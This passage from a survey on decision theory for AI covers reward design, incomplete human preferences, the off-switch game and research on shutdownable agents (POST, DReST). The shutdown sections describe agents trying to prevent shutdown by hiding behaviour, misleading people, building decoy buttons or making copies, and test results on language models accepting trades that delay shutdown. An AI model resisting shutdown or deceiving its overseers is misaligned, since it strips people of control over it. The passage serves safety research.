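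Applying the utility to the average breaks independence. Getting (4,4) for certain has a utility of 4, so it is better than getting (10,0) for certain, which has a utility of 0. Mixing each of them half and half with (0,10) reverses this preference. The first mixture averages (2,7), with a utility of 2, and the second averages (5,5), with a utility of 5. The preference reverses because (0,10) makes up for what (10,0) lacks, much as the yellow bet hedged the black one on Ellsberg's urn.

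No single reward can express this objective, even one that depends on the whole history. The objective gives a coin toss a score of 5 and each of its two results on its own a score of 0. Under any single reward, the expected total for the toss is halfway between the totals for its two results, so the toss can't be better than both.

Applying the utility to each run satisfies all four standard axioms, because it gives every whole run a utility and averages them. It usually violates the fifth. After four English posts and no French ones, another English post adds nothing to the smaller total, while a French post adds 1. The value of the next step therefore depends on the totals so far. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out that this invalidates the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the next reward and the discounted value of what follows. Many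 learning algorithms rely on that equation.

The designer can again solve the problem by recording more in the state, in this case the running totals, and then rewarding the assistant for each increase in the smaller total. Abel and Ho describe a 2025 paper by Ávila Pires and colleagues that uses a "stock" in a similar way to let an agent pursue goals such as keeping a total within a range.

Bowling and colleagues treat a penalty for variable totals as another violation of the fifth axiom. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. With a large penalty, it should choose the opposite of the first reward, so it needs to remember what it received. Memory solves the problem in this example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. If the penalty is four times the variance, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth −0.5, less than a certain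 0.

Which version to use depends on whether one run can make up for another. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about her own result, so the utility should apply to each run. Similarly, if the assistant posts urgent local warnings, next week's posts can't make up for a week without French. If it posts recipes, French readers can wait, so the average may be the right measure.

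A third possibility is to apply the utility at every step, which gives an ordinary Markov reward. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends this when a combination of rewards is good or bad at the moment it occurs, for example when a machine must never be both fast and close to a person. This approach would be useless for the websites, because every post is in only one language, so the smaller reward is always 0.

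A common way to speed up learning is to add small rewards for progress towards the goal. A nonlinear utility function can distort these added rewards, so *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that designers may need to treat them as a separate objective.

### Limits on an average

Developers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose a developer wants replies to be as useful as possible, with no more than 1 per cent of them harmful, and can choose between three policies.

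| Policy | Usefulness | Harmful replies | Score if each harmful reply costs 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 8 | 2% | 3 |
| Moderate | 5 | 1% | 2.5 |
| Cautious | 3 | 0% | 3 |

The developer prefers moderate to bold, because bold exceeds the limit. But if we mix each half and half with cautious, both mixtures are within the limit. The bold mixture has a usefulness of 5.5 and the moderate mixture has 4, so the developer now prefers the bold mixture. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that such objectives violate independence, and another to show that they violate continuity.

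The last column shows what goes wrong if the developer replaces the limit on harm with a penalty for it. The best policy is to always be bold if the penalty is below 250 and to always be cautious if it is above 250. At exactly 250, these two policies and every mixture of them tie, even though always being bold produces twice the permitted harm. The best policy within the limit is to choose between bold and cautious at random with equal chances, but no penalty makes that mixture score higher than all the others.

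It is possible to give up continuity and keep independence. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, replace the single reward with a list in order of priority, so that later entries only break ties. They also assume memorylessness, which means that adding the same first event to two futures either keeps their ranking or makes all futures equally good. The result is

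$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),$$

where $e$ is an event and $\tau$ is the sequence that follows. The reward $r(e)$ is now a list, and the discount $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix that lets higher priorities affect lower ones but not the reverse.

Much of the usual theory still holds. In a finite problem with suitable discounting, a single policy that needs neither memory nor randomisation is still best from every starting state. In a constrained problem, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which their agents satisfy and constrained agents don't. They offer no new learning algorithm and recommend the approach only for objectives that can't be traded off.

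### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further than Sutton's hypothesis by proposing that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Their best argument is that maximising even a simple reward requires many abilities in a complex enough world. An agent that gets 1 for every round pebble it collects might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Researchers would then not need separate objectives for perception, language or social skill.

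Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that no weights will select certain compromises, such as the (4,4) website policy, and argued for vector rewards. If English posts have weight $w$ and French posts $1-w$, then (4,4) always scores 4, while the better of (10,0) and (0,10) always scores at least 5.

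This is a good objection to weighted sums but a weaker one to single rewards, because a reward for increases in the smaller total is also a single number and selects (4,4). A single reward still cannot express objectives that violate the axioms, such as strict priorities and limits on averages.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and they value food more when they are hungry. But a single reward can depend on how hungry the animal is, so it can represent this change in value. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from the pursuit of a fixed objective.

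Their strongest argument is about building and supervising AI. Adding rewards loses information, because (10,0) and (5,5) have the same sum. An agent that learns about each reward separately can switch to a different compromise almost immediately when its users' priorities change, and it can report which objective it sacrificed. It may also detect that it has never faced a particular trade-off. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could hand the decision to a person or shut down safely, if there is time.

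The pebble argument is about how intelligence could arise, not about which objective would be safe to give it, so none of this contradicts it. Vamplew and colleagues note that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They also concede that a superhuman AI might deceive its overseers, and a list of rewards doesn't guarantee that people could control it.

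Somebody still has to choose the utility function that combines the rewards. Without one, a list of rewards leaves some policies unranked, just as a set of utility functions does. The designer of the website assistant would know that (5,5) is better than (4,4), but could not rank (4,4) against (10,0).

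## Learning objectives from people who cannot rank every option

Developers who can't write down a reward usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Annotators usually have to pick one answer from each pair, even if they have no preference.

### From choices to scores

The standard formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that an annotator picks $A$ over $B$ to

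$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If annotators pick the two-line summary over the long mortgage answer 65 per cent of the time, and the data contain no other comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62.

The formula is the two-option case of what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{\beta EU}$. At $\beta=0$ the annotator chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best option. Under this model, an annotator has one utility function and makes mistakes, mostly when two options are nearly equally good.

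The model assumes completeness, as any single score does, so it treats every even split as indifference. It also assumes a strong form of transitivity. If annotators pick $X$ over $Y$ and $Y$ over $Z$ 65 per cent of the time each, the model implies that they pick $X$ over $Z$ about 78 per cent of the time.

When annotators choose from more than two answers, the general formula assumes that adding an option never changes the odds between the others. Suppose an annotator is equally likely to pick a long answer or a summary, and we add a reworded copy of the long answer with the same score. The formula gives each of the three a probability of one-third, which raises the chance of a long answer to two-thirds. An annotator choosing only by length would still pick each length half the time.

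Now suppose annotators split evenly between the summary and the long answer, and also between the summary and the improved long answer. The formula can fit both splits only if all three scores are equal, but then it can't predict that annotators prefer the improved version to the original. If they pick the improved version over the original 95 per cent of the time, and each pair is equally common in the data, the best fit puts the summary's score halfway between the other two. The fitted model then predicts that annotators will pick the improved version over the original 79 per cent of the time, and that they will pick the improved version over the summary, and the summary over the original, 66 per cent of the time each. It understates the annotators' preference for the improved version over the original and predicts preferences in the other two pairs that they don't have.

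Annotators compare finished answers rather than lotteries, so their choices don't test independence or continuity. Developers impose these axioms when they train an AI to maximise its average score. The gap between two answers' scores depends on how reliably annotators agree, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. Suppose 99 per cent of them prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and 99 per cent prefer a correct drug dose to a dangerous one. Both gaps are about 4.6. Unless other comparisons correct this, removing a spelling mistake from one answer raises the average score as much as giving a dangerous dose in another lowers it.

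### How often people have no ranking

A forced choice doesn't show whether the person had a preference, so experimenters have tried other designs. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave participants 21 choices between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Participants knew the mix in only one urn. Either urn paid 15 euros if the participant's colour came up, and the chance of winning with the known urn changed by 5 percentage points from one choice to the next. Participants could also let a fair random device choose.

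Someone who assigns a single probability to the unknown urn is indifferent in at most one of the 21 choices, so she has a reason to use the device in at most one of them. Of the 35 people whose choices Cettolin and Riedl analysed, 48 per cent used it at least twice. They left out another 20 who had made a clearly bad choice at one end of the list, but including them gave similar results.

Carelessness about small differences doesn't explain this well. When a sure payment of 7.50 euros replaced the unknown urn, 90 per cent of participants used the device at most once. In another version, when the prize for the unknown urn rose to 20 euros, people used the device at higher known chances of winning than before. We would expect this shift if they assigned the unknown urn a range of probabilities.

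But hedging could also produce the pattern. Suppose someone's preferences are complete and follow the variational model, with a penalty of $2(b-1/2)^2$ on a winning probability of $b$ in the unknown urn. If the prize has utility 1, she values a bet on that urn at 0.375. A coin toss between this bet and a known 40 per cent chance is worth about 0.42 to her, because it halves her exposure to the unknown urn. She strictly prefers the coin toss to either bet alone when the known chance is 35 or 40 per cent, even though she can rank every option. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore claim only that about half of their participants made choices that cannot satisfy both completeness and certainty-independence.

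A newer experiment suggests that hedging only partly explains why people deliberately randomise. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a mechanism that identifies which choices are compatible with broad classes of complete preferences. When people's choices violated subjective expected utility, flexible models with complete preferences often couldn't explain them either. Halevy et al. attribute deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

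Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people more directly whether they could rank their options. Their 639 participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage careful answers, the experimenters told participants that an algorithm would learn from their rankings, ignore their "don't know" answers, and choose a gamble on their behalf.

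Thirty-nine per cent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Most of these gaps seem to have come from unsettled attitudes to risk rather than vague probabilities, so a set of utility functions would describe these people better than a credal set. Among people who were certain of their probability for a verb, 36 per cent said at least once that they didn't know, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The overall share was also the same when the experimenters stated the probability.

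The same people also compared the gambles without the options "don't know" and "the same", so they had to choose one. These forced choices violated transitivity far more often, and gaps and ties explained about a third of the violations. Between the two rounds, 95 per cent of participants reversed at least one strict preference, which Nielsen and Rigotti interpret as a sign of hidden incompleteness. But someone who made a random slip on 6 per cent of 50 questions would also have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one reversal. Better evidence of hidden incompleteness is that the questions with the most reversals were also the ones that other people most often said they couldn't answer.

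Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices are probably a fair approximation for simple gambles. When they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who said "don't know" at least once rose to 76 per cent. A language model's answers can differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, so choosing between them may be more like choosing between complex gambles than simple ones, though neither team asked people to compare texts.

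### A machine that can act, wait or defer

Benavoli and colleagues study what such gaps mean for an AI that learns what a person wants. They build on the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and first developed their version in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). In their version, a person and a machine play, and the machine's payoff is the person's utility.

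1. Chance determines the person's utility function and the errors she will make. The machine doesn't observe either.
2. The person sends the machine a message, which is a set of comparisons between options.
3. The machine uses the comparisons to form a probability distribution over her utility function, and finds a proposal that might improve on the status quo.
4. The machine carries out the proposal, does nothing, or defers to the person. If it defers, she either allows the proposal or switches the machine off, which keeps the status quo.

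In the running example, the person handles refund requests for an online shop. She might refund a customer immediately, while the machine might propose having him send the product back for inspection first.

Suppose the machine thinks the proposal is better than the status quo by an amount with a normal distribution, mean $m$ and standard deviation $q$. The person judges each option with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. Compared with the status quo, acting is worth $m$ and doing nothing is worth 0. From the formulas in the paper, deferring is worth

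$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)+\frac{q^2}{s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{q^2+2\sigma^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left. The table gives the value of deferring when $m=1$, so acting immediately is always worth 1.

| Machine's uncertainty, $q$ | Person makes no errors ($\sigma=0$) | Person makes errors ($\sigma=1$) |
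|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.26 |

If the person makes no errors, deferring to her is never worse than acting, because she allows good proposals and stops bad ones. If she makes errors and the machine is certain of her utility function, deferring can only introduce mistakes. If she makes errors and the machine is uncertain of her utility function, it defers when the expected benefit of the information in her decision exceeds the expected loss from her errors.

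The result changes if the machine is penalised for asking. A penalty of 0.3 would lower the bottom-right value from 1.26 to 0.96, and the machine would act without asking. With any penalty, a machine that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no errors. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep control not to penalise the machine for asking.

They also ran 1,000 simulations, each of which drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and let four learners decide what to do. One learner kept only the best-fitting utility function, much as an ordinary reward model does, and it never deferred. The other three approximated the whole distribution, and their decisions differed little from one another. The formula already implies that the first learner never defers, so the simulations are more useful for showing that a rough approximation of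 the uncertainty may be good enough. Maximising a single estimated utility function gives a system no reason to ask, though a designer could add a rule that it must ask whenever two scores are close.

### How two values can look like noise

So far the person has had one utility function. Suppose she has two and can't rank options on which they disagree. Benavoli and colleagues assume that when she has to choose, she gives the first utility function a weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, and that the weight varies from one choice to the next. They draw it from a beta distribution with mean $t$ and strength $s$, where a larger $s$ means less variation. If $s$ is large, the probability that she picks $x$ over $y$ is approximately

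$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the advantages of $x$ over $y$ on the two utility functions.

The long mortgage answer has values $(10,2)$ and the summary $(4,9)$, so the long answer's advantages are 6 and −7. The weight has a mean of 0.5 and a strength of 25, and $\tau$ is 0.1. At the mean weight, the long answer scores 6 and the summary 6.5. She picks the long answer with probability $\Phi(-0.5/1.3)$, or about 35 per cent of the time. She makes no mistakes about either value, but a learner that assumes a single utility function will treat her choices as noisy.

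The noise is uneven, however. If we offer her the original long answer and the improved one, $(11,3)$, the improved version is better on both of her values, and she picks it every time. A learner that assumed equal noise for every pair and was fitted to the 35 per cent would predict that she picks it only 78 per cent of the time. If the data contain repeated comparisons, uneven noise is therefore a clue that values conflict.

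Repeated comparisons also need to come from the same people. If 35 per cent of annotators always want the long answer and the rest always want the summary, the pooled data look the same as those from one conflicted person who chooses the long answer 35 per cent of the time. When annotators are divided in this way, an assistant should find out which answer its user prefers. Asking a conflicted user once may not be enough, because she may reverse her answer the next day.

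In the game, forcing her to choose makes a machine stop deferring if it has her utility functions and evaluates the results at her mean weight. Keeping the summary is then worth 6.5, while letting her choose is worth about 6.33 because she takes the long answer 35 per cent of the time. The machine therefore keeps the summary without letting her choose, although she doesn't prefer it. Benavoli and colleagues consider the current way of collecting preference data flawed from the start for this reason. The damage depends on how often annotators face such conflicts, which simulations can't measure.

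### When "cannot compare" is an allowed answer

The proposed remedy lets the person say that she can't compare two options, and gives the machine a list of utilities for each option. The machine then rules out an action only if another is better by every utility on the list. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person makes no errors, the machine never rules out deferring to her, which recovers much of the earlier result for people with conflicting values. If she does make errors and the machine is certain of her utilities, it still rules out deferring.

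But this guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the machine need not take an action that isn't ruled out. Suppose the summary is the status quo and the machine proposes the long answer. If it defers, the person keeps the summary, since the long answer isn't better on both of her values. Deferring and doing nothing therefore both give $(4,9)$, while acting gives $(10,2)$. None of the three is ruled out, so the comparison also allows the machine to send the long answer without asking.

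Benavoli and colleagues say that in such cases the machine remains undecided and takes no action. Taking no action is an additional rule, similar to Bewley's inertia assumption, and it works only if there is an acceptable status quo. A shop can keep its usual refund policy, but a user who has asked how mortgages work needs an answer, and sending nothing would be worse for both kinds of reader. The designer then has to specify whether the system should ask the user, pick one answer or offer both.

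Two utility functions can be learned from choices, at least in a small example. Benavoli and colleagues used 100 simulated choices among 60 options to recover a pair of functions that led to the same choices as the original pair. The learning algorithm was given the number of functions in advance. A developer working with real annotators would have to work out how many values affect their choices, and would probably need much more data.

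The theorems also depend on how people resolve conflicts. Instead of applying a randomly varying weight, someone might follow a fixed tie-breaking habit, such as always picking the shorter answer. Her choices would then look consistent, and a learner couldn't detect the gap in her preferences from forced choices.

The game also assumes that the person is honest, since she has no reason to lie to a machine that works for her. Paid annotators compare answers on behalf of other people, and some might choose "cannot compare" to save effort. Nielsen and Rigotti's incentive could help if annotators later received something that the system chose for them. The guarantees can also fail if the person's beliefs about the facts differ from the machine's, because she may then reject a proposal that would have served her well.

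### Other models of people's choices

Developers could keep a single score and record ties. The simplest version is Luce's semiorder, which treats two answers as tied when their scores differ by less than a threshold. This suits an annotator who can't see small differences, because the system can then safely pick either answer. It can't safely do so if the annotator was torn between two important values. A form with separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't say" would let developers distinguish the two cases.

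If developers discard the pairs that annotators skip, the reward model still scores both answers in each pair based on other comparisons, and training then favours the answer with the higher score. To preserve the gap in people's rankings, the model has to predict when they would abstain, and the developer has to decide what the system does with that prediction.

A more flexible approach drops the scores and trains a model to take two answers and predict which one people pick. Such a model can represent cycles, as the function $\varphi(A,B)$ does for preferences that aren't transitive. When there are cycles, there may be no best answer, but with finitely many answers, some random mixture always exists that no single answer beats more than half the time. For example, if two-thirds of the time people pick $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, the mixture gives each answer a probability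 of one-third.

This approach also handles the mortgage answers better than Bradley-Terry scores do. If people nearly always pick the improved long answer over the original and split evenly between either one and the summary, the method drops the original. It permits the improved version, the summary or any mixture of the two, which agrees with maximality. But it treats all even splits alike, so the system has no special reason to ask the user when a split comes from a conflict.

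Models based on prospect theory address a different problem, which is that people's choices can change with how an option is described. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on two programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths. The numbers were equivalent, but the groups' preferences differed predictably. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight.

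A training objective can use the same idea by scoring each answer relative to a reference point. The system can then learn from "good" and "bad" labels on single answers, so nobody has to compare the long answer with the summary, and a user who finds both good can label them that way. However, the trained system still ranks the two by a single number, and the user never sees that ranking.

Modelling people's biases also requires knowing which choices are biased. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a list of known biases may be incomplete, and cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simple explanations doesn't identify the biased choices either. The same choices could come from someone pursuing her preferences with some biases or from someone systematically acting against her preferences.

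### Norms in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, often only when asked, and those preferences change with time and context. Learning a reward therefore suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For other tasks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

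The assistant would then not need to know which answer to the mortgage question is better overall. A norm for assistants might require it to get the figures right, follow any request about length, and either ask or start with the short version if the user hasn't specified a length. Such a norm guides the assistant when the user's preferences have a gap, and it can treat gaps differently. For instance, it can allow an arbitrary choice of length but require the assistant to ask before spending the user's money.

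Norms can also leave a choice unsettled. An assistant may have to choose between an answer that is slightly misleading and one that reveals something private, and people who agreed on norms of honesty and privacy may be unable to say which breach is worse. Developers would probably still train the system on human judgements, such as which of two answers is more honest. Those judgements may also be incomplete, but they address a narrower question than which answer is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current training for mixing up the two kinds of judgement. If developers collected them separately, they could at least see which norms conflict in a given case, and decide in advance when the system should refer the choice to a person.

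## Two designs for agents that accept shutdown

An AI that refers hard choices to people leaves them little control if it can stop them from switching it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to build a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents with fairly ordinary preferences will often try to control the button. Researchers have since proposed one design that drops completeness and another that drops continuity.

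### Why an agent acts on a preference about the button

Suppose an agent has three options that differ only in how likely it thinks someone is to press its shutdown button. It estimates the probability as $g$ if it leaves the button alone, $f$ if it tries to prevent the press, and $h$ if it tries to cause the press, where $f < g < h$. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately.

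Thornley's theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It prefers $X$ to $Y$ exactly when it prefers a larger chance of $X$, with $Y$ otherwise, to a smaller one.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between lotteries it is indifferent between.
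- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it, and to get the button pressed if it prefers what happens when someone does.

The proof starts from the last two assumptions, which imply that the agent values shutting down the same whichever option led to it, and that the same is true of continuing. The options then differ only in how likely shutdown is, so the agent picks the one that makes its preferred result most likely. For example, suppose continuing is worth 10 and shutting down 4, and the probability of shutdown is 0.3 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent the press and 0.6 if it tries to cause it. The options are worth 8.2, 9.4 and 6.4, so the agent tries to prevent the press. If we swap the two values,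 trying to cause the press is best, at 7.6.

Completeness is not one of the six assumptions, and the theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. But Thornley's second theorem shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences can rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run.

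A third theorem implies that an agent more willing to wait for results will give up more to control the shutdown button. Such patience usually makes an agent more useful. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It would also rather discover 101 facts at the second step than discover 50 at the first and be shut down before the second. It would therefore give up the 50 facts to stop someone from pressing the button.

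A designer who wants to avoid these results has to drop an assumption. Dropping the assumption that the agent can think one step ahead would leave it of little use. It looks easier to make the agent averse to manipulating the button, since developers could penalise it during training for blocking the button. But an agent can also keep people from pressing the button by hiding its behaviour, misleading them, building a decoy button or making copies that ignore the button. Thornley argues that nobody can yet tell whether training has produced a general aversion to manipulation or only an aversion to the methods that came up in training. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually valuable opportunity.

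### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal is to give up completeness. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions up to shutdown. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. In the example with facts, it prefers more facts to fewer among short runs and among long runs, but has no preference in any of the 36 pairs that combine a short run with a long one. These are gaps rather than ties, because adding a fact to one side of a pair never creates a preference.

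"Preference" here describes behaviour. The agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it always chooses $X$ over $Y$, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that satisfies POST and can pick any of the twelve runs will therefore choose a length at random and then always take the run with five facts.

Outside a simple test, such an agent rarely chooses between lengths directly. Its actions only change how likely each length is, so it chooses between lotteries. Choosing at random between lengths therefore doesn't imply choosing at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to a property he calls Neutrality, meaning the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

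One of the test questions for language models, which ask about a legal summary scored from 0 to 10, shows what this means.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write a script to run for longer | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral agent doesn't, because the script lowers its score by 2 whichever length it gets.

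The step from POST to Neutrality depends on the condition that an agent should not spend resources to make one lottery more likely than another if it lacks a preference between them. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) explain this with a coin toss. Someone who is content to settle a choice by tossing a coin would be foolish to pay to bias the coin, since she could have picked the option she wanted for free. They expect training to teach capable agents to satisfy the condition, because violating it wastes resources.

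*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) reaches the stronger conclusion that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. One such rule gives each possible length a fixed weight, even if the agent's actions change that length's probability. With equal weights, working normally in the example above is worth 6 and writing the script is worth 4.

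Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only if resistance makes the agent perform worse. Thornley and colleagues assume that whenever an agent can resist, it can also allow shutdown in a way that leaves the same lengths possible, is at least as good at every length and is better at one. This is plausible when resistance takes time or computing power that the agent could use for its task. But if an action improves the agent's score at every length and also happens to disable the off-switch, a neutral agent will take it. It might also copy itself to help with its task. Exact copies would be neutral too, and a neutral agent would not accept a lower score to hide them, but people still might not be able to shut them all down.

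### A reward for varying the length

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same task many times. Each attempt is a mini-episode, and a series of them is a meta-episode. In mini-episode $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N(l)-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

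where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $l$ is the length of the current run, and $N(l)$ is how often the agent has already chosen that length in the series. $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the largest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of length $l$.

The exponent is the number of times the agent has chosen that length minus the number of times it would have chosen it if it had divided its choices equally. Suppose $\lambda=0.9$, there are two lengths, and the agent has made eight short runs and two long ones. An equal split would be five of each, so in the next mini-episode the agent receives $0.9^3\approx0.73$ times the basic reward for a short run and $0.9^{-3}\approx1.37$ times the basic reward for a long one.

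The agent could do best by alternating between lengths, but it can't tell one mini-episode from another, so its best policy is to choose a length at random. In a series of two mini-episodes, an agent that collects everything gets $1+0.9^{0.5}\approx1.949$ if it always picks the same length, and about 2.001 on average if it gives each length an equal chance. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over more than one mini-episode chooses all lengths equally often and does as well as possible at each.

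They measure these two properties separately. A policy's usefulness is the average share of the available coins that it collects, given the length it chose:

$$\text{usefulness}=\sum_l P(l)\,\frac{E[C\mid l]}{\max E[C\mid l]},$$

where $C$ is the total value of the coins it collects. Its neutrality score measures how unpredictable the length is:

$$\text{neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2P(l).$$

With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit, a 90/10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

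Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could collect in a run of the same length, so an agent can get the top score without collecting the most coins overall. If short runs offer at most two coins and long runs three, an agent that always chooses a short run and collects both coins has a usefulness of 1. Counting total coins would reward the agent for always choosing long runs, which is the preference the design is meant to avoid.

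### Results in small grids

Thornley and colleagues first tested the reward on simple agents that move around a small grid. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a square that delays shutdown by four more steps. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins.

The ordinary agents nearly always delayed shutdown and had an average neutrality score of 0.20. The DReST agents delayed it about half the time and scored 0.99. Usefulness was 0.94 for the ordinary agents and 0.90 for the DReST agents, and both groups learned about equally fast. DReST doesn't need many more attempts because the agent learns from each one both how to collect coins and how to vary the length.

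A developer would often not know $m$, the best possible result at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by $m$ and made one length up to 100 times more or less valuable than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither length was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 means the agent picks the less common length about 11 per cent of the time. They argue that this is enough, since paying to bias a coin is just as foolish if the coin was already biased. A rough estimate of $m$ may therefore be good enough.

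### Larger agents and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested DReST on neural networks and on tasks the agents had not seen in training. The first version of the paper, from April, reported that a fine-tuned language model had reached maximum usefulness and almost maximum neutrality. The team later found that some of its language-model results were partly due to the order of the answer options. A model that tends to pick the first option can appear to choose randomly when the order changes. In October 2026 the team published new experiments in which larger models were given the options in random order and reasoned briefly before answering.

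The results for agents in grids hardly changed. Cullen's team trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. On unfamiliar grids, DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored 0. DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so choosing at random may have kept the DReST agents from memorizing those grids.

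The new language-model experiments used four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each training question described a task and asked the model to choose when it would shut down and whether to deliver the better or the worse version of its work. On new tasks, the DReST models had neutrality scores of 0.65 to 0.88 and usefulness scores of at least 0.99. The highest neutrality score for an untrained model was 0.23, and no model trained with an ordinary reward averaged above 0.06. Since the team estimated each neutrality score from only eight answers, even a perfectly random choice would average about 0.90. The answers also varied when the order of the options stayed fixed, so order effects explain little of the randomness in these experiments.

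These models had trained only on direct choices between lengths. The harder test was whether they would turn down a trade that delayed shutdown but lowered the score at each length, as in the example of the legal summary. In every question, accepting the trade raised the expected score. After the first results, the team added a second set of questions in which the expected gain was small. The table shows how often the models accepted the trade.

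| Model | Ordinary training | DReST | Ordinary training, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

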